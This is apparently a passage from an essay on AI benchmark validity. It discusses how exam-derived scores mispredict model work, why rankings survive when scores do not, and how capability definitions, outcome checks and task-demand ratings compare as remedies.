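Many benchmarks borrow questions from human examinations, and their results are easy to misread. Branford and Kraft cite a 2023 news headline that GPT-4 had beaten 90 percent of people taking the bar examination. An employer can reasonably expect good legal work from a person with that result, because examination performance and the quality of legal work are correlated among people. But that correlation depends on how skills are correlated in people.

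Suppose that legal work depends equally on the knowledge the examination tests and on practical judgment, which the examination doesn't test, and that the two correlate .6 among people. Someone at the 90th percentile on the examination is 1.28 standard deviations above average in knowledge. On average, that person will be 0.77 standard deviations above average in judgment and 1.15 above average at the work. A model with the same examination score might have judgment two standard deviations below the human average. Its work would then be 0.40 standard deviations below average, which no one could tell from its examination score.

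Examiners also leave out skills that nearly all candidates have. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition taken without a calculator, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A person who can solve its problems can also multiply large numbers, given enough time. Bean and colleagues note that language models struggle with larger numbers, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it calculates with them. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, but an examination designed for people will not show which other ordinary skills a model lacks.

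Some evidence suggests that skills correlate differently in models than in people. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, estimated separate abilities for 15 language models. Knowledge depended mainly on model size, whereas training models to reason step by step improved their logical and quantitative reasoning, even in small models with limited knowledge. Developers can therefore raise one ability much more than the other.

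Models' skills are still related, since benchmark scores correlate across models even more strongly than mental test scores do across people. A bar examination might predict which of two models will do better legal work. But researchers would have to examine the work of many models to estimate how strongly scores predict its quality and what level of work to expect from a given score, because neither can be inferred from results among lawyers.

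### Rankings can survive when scores do not

A buyer choosing between two models needs to know only which one ranks higher, and rankings are often more stable than scores, but judging whether a model can do a job requires the score itself to be meaningful.

Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models mostly kept their order. Patel and colleagues cite this study in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* as evidence that ranks fall on new data, although the drop was mainly in accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different in content. The designs ranked in the same order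 as on ImageNet.

Language models are harder to compare than the models in the ImageNet studies, which had largely learned from the same images. Developers train language models on different data, so one model may have had much more practice than another at the kind of task in a benchmark. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to even out this practice by training every model further on the same material for a benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the rankings then agreed much more closely from one benchmark to another.

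This suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the method measures how good a model could become with further training, and most buyers use a model without it. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which the developers of most leading models don't provide.

### What each remedy would catch

Researchers have proposed three main ways to make benchmark forecasts more reliable. The first is to define the capability before writing the test. The second is to check scores against later outcomes and leave the definition open. The third is to rate what each task demands and compare the ratings with a profile of the model's abilities. The table shows how each would deal with the failures above.

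| Cause of failure | Define the capability | Check against outcomes | Rate the demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions seen in training | Partly, with hidden questions | Yes, after a delay | Partly, by rating how unusual a question is |
| Faulty tasks | Yes, if experts review each task | Yes, but not which tasks | Sometimes, if strong models fail easy tasks |
| Tuning to a leaderboard | Partly, with hidden questions | Yes, after a delay | Not directly |
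| Different software | Only if the definition covers it | Yes, if the outcomes come from the software in use | No, unless each setup has its own profile |
| Borrowed human examinations | Yes | Yes | Partly, by showing what else the work demands |

### Defining the capability first

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

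They propose that developers define the capability and its parts, choose a representative sample of tasks, check for questions that models have already seen, keep some questions hidden and examine why models fail. For example, they recommend measuring how much of the difficulty of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, comes from reading comprehension and how much from reasoning. A developer who followed this checklist would probably have caught many of the faults in the coding benchmarks.

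Two other proposals focus more on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, recommend starting from the claim and asking what evidence it needs. The score is nearly enough to support a claim that a model can answer a certain set of questions, but a claim that it reasons well needs much more evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, similarly argue that a score alone describes performance on one dataset. Any broader conclusion rests on further assumptions, which researchers should state and test.

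None of this shows that better-defined benchmarks make better forecasts. Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that satisfy more of the checklist predict outcomes more accurately, and when two of their reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The available evidence is discouraging, since the corrected benchmarks in Gevers and Daelemans' study did not substantially improve the forecasts. Careful definitions may matter more for interpreting scores than for using them to rank models.

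Branford and Kraft doubt that technical improvements are enough, because high scores bring prestige, investment and influence to the companies that can afford to pursue them. They point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and that the arrangement was secret until OpenAI announced its results with o3. Only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. They don't show that OpenAI broke this agreement, and they acknowledge that widespread misconduct is hard to prove. The incentives they describe could lead developers to ignore a voluntary checklist. But OpenAI's audits are a partial counterexample, because the company publicly rejected two benchmarks on which scores had been rising, despite its strong interest in high scores.

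### Checking scores against outcomes

An organisation can measure how well benchmark scores predict the outcomes it cares about without defining the capability. If contamination, faulty tasks or tuning has made the scores uninformative, they will correlate weakly with those outcomes, even if nobody knows which problem is responsible.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues propose ranking AI agents partly by how well their results carry over to new tasks, and they describe three ways to check this. The mildest holds back a random sample of scenarios. A harder one ranks agents on all but one type of equipment and then tests them on the type left out, for example to see whether a ranking based on chillers holds for hydraulic pumps. The third rewords the tasks or adds irrelevant details without changing what the agent has to do.

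The proposal has little evidence behind it so far, as Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments and have not settled the formula for their combined score. Their main test of whether existing leaderboards are inadequate also seems too easy to pass, because they would count a rank correlation below .85 on at least two of the three checks in their favour. Two sets of scores that each have a reliability of .80 will correlate at only about .80 even if the agents' true order is identical. The paper gives a reason to expect such noise. On one industrial benchmark, agreement between AI graders was .61, where 1 is perfect, compared with .74 to .82 between human experts.

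New scenarios are also still test tasks, so all three checks could succeed while the agents failed in a real factory. Checking against maintenance results would be more convincing, but it takes time. The best score on a benchmark can rise from 23 to 80 percent in eight months, so a year of results will mostly describe models that buyers no longer consider. Whether the relation between scores and results would hold for newer models is a matter of judgment, and knowing why it held for older ones helps in making that judgment.

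In the contest, the execution scores failed to predict hidden results, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether the cause was tuning, unfamiliar equipment or too few scenarios. Hidden questions would correct for tuning, a wider range of equipment for unfamiliarity, and a longer test for too few scenarios.

### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues developed 18 scales to rate what a question demands, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, and a separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written guidelines.

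A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. The ratings also show where a benchmark's label is misleading, as with a civil service examination that supposedly tested logical reasoning but made substantial demands on many other abilities.

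Zhou and colleagues made forecasts by training a statistical program on the ratings and on each model's past successes and failures. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, which is the chance that the program assigned a higher probability of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives .50.

The average AUROC was .84 for new questions from familiar tasks, .81 for tasks left out of the training data, and .75 for whole benchmarks left out. For comparison, the team trained a language model to forecast success directly from the text of each question. Its AUROC was also .84 on familiar tasks, but fell to .79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

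This is the most direct evidence on whether a theory of the capability would help. The demand ratings added nothing to a forecast based on past results when the questions resembled past ones, but they were useful when the questions were new. Cronbach and Meehl thought that this is also when a forecaster needs some idea of what a test measures. The theory behind the scales is modest. It draws on categories from human and animal psychology, adapted for machines, and doesn't explain how a model produces its answers. The statistical program can work even if those categories don't correspond to real mechanisms, as long as the ratings describe tasks in a way that carries over from one task to another.

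Prediction accuracy fell most for models trained to reason step by step, as most leading models now do. On new benchmarks, AUROC dropped by .05 to .11 for these models and by .01 to .06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in their collection of tasks and to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. They expect broader coverage to restore the accuracy but have not tested this.

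The study also forecasts which questions a given model will answer correctly, not which of several models will do a job best. Nearly all the questions had checkable answers, and few required a model to act over many steps or deal with people. A firm could test the method by rating the demands of tasks in its own records and seeing whether those ratings are better than an agent's overall benchmark score at predicting which of the agent's work is accepted.
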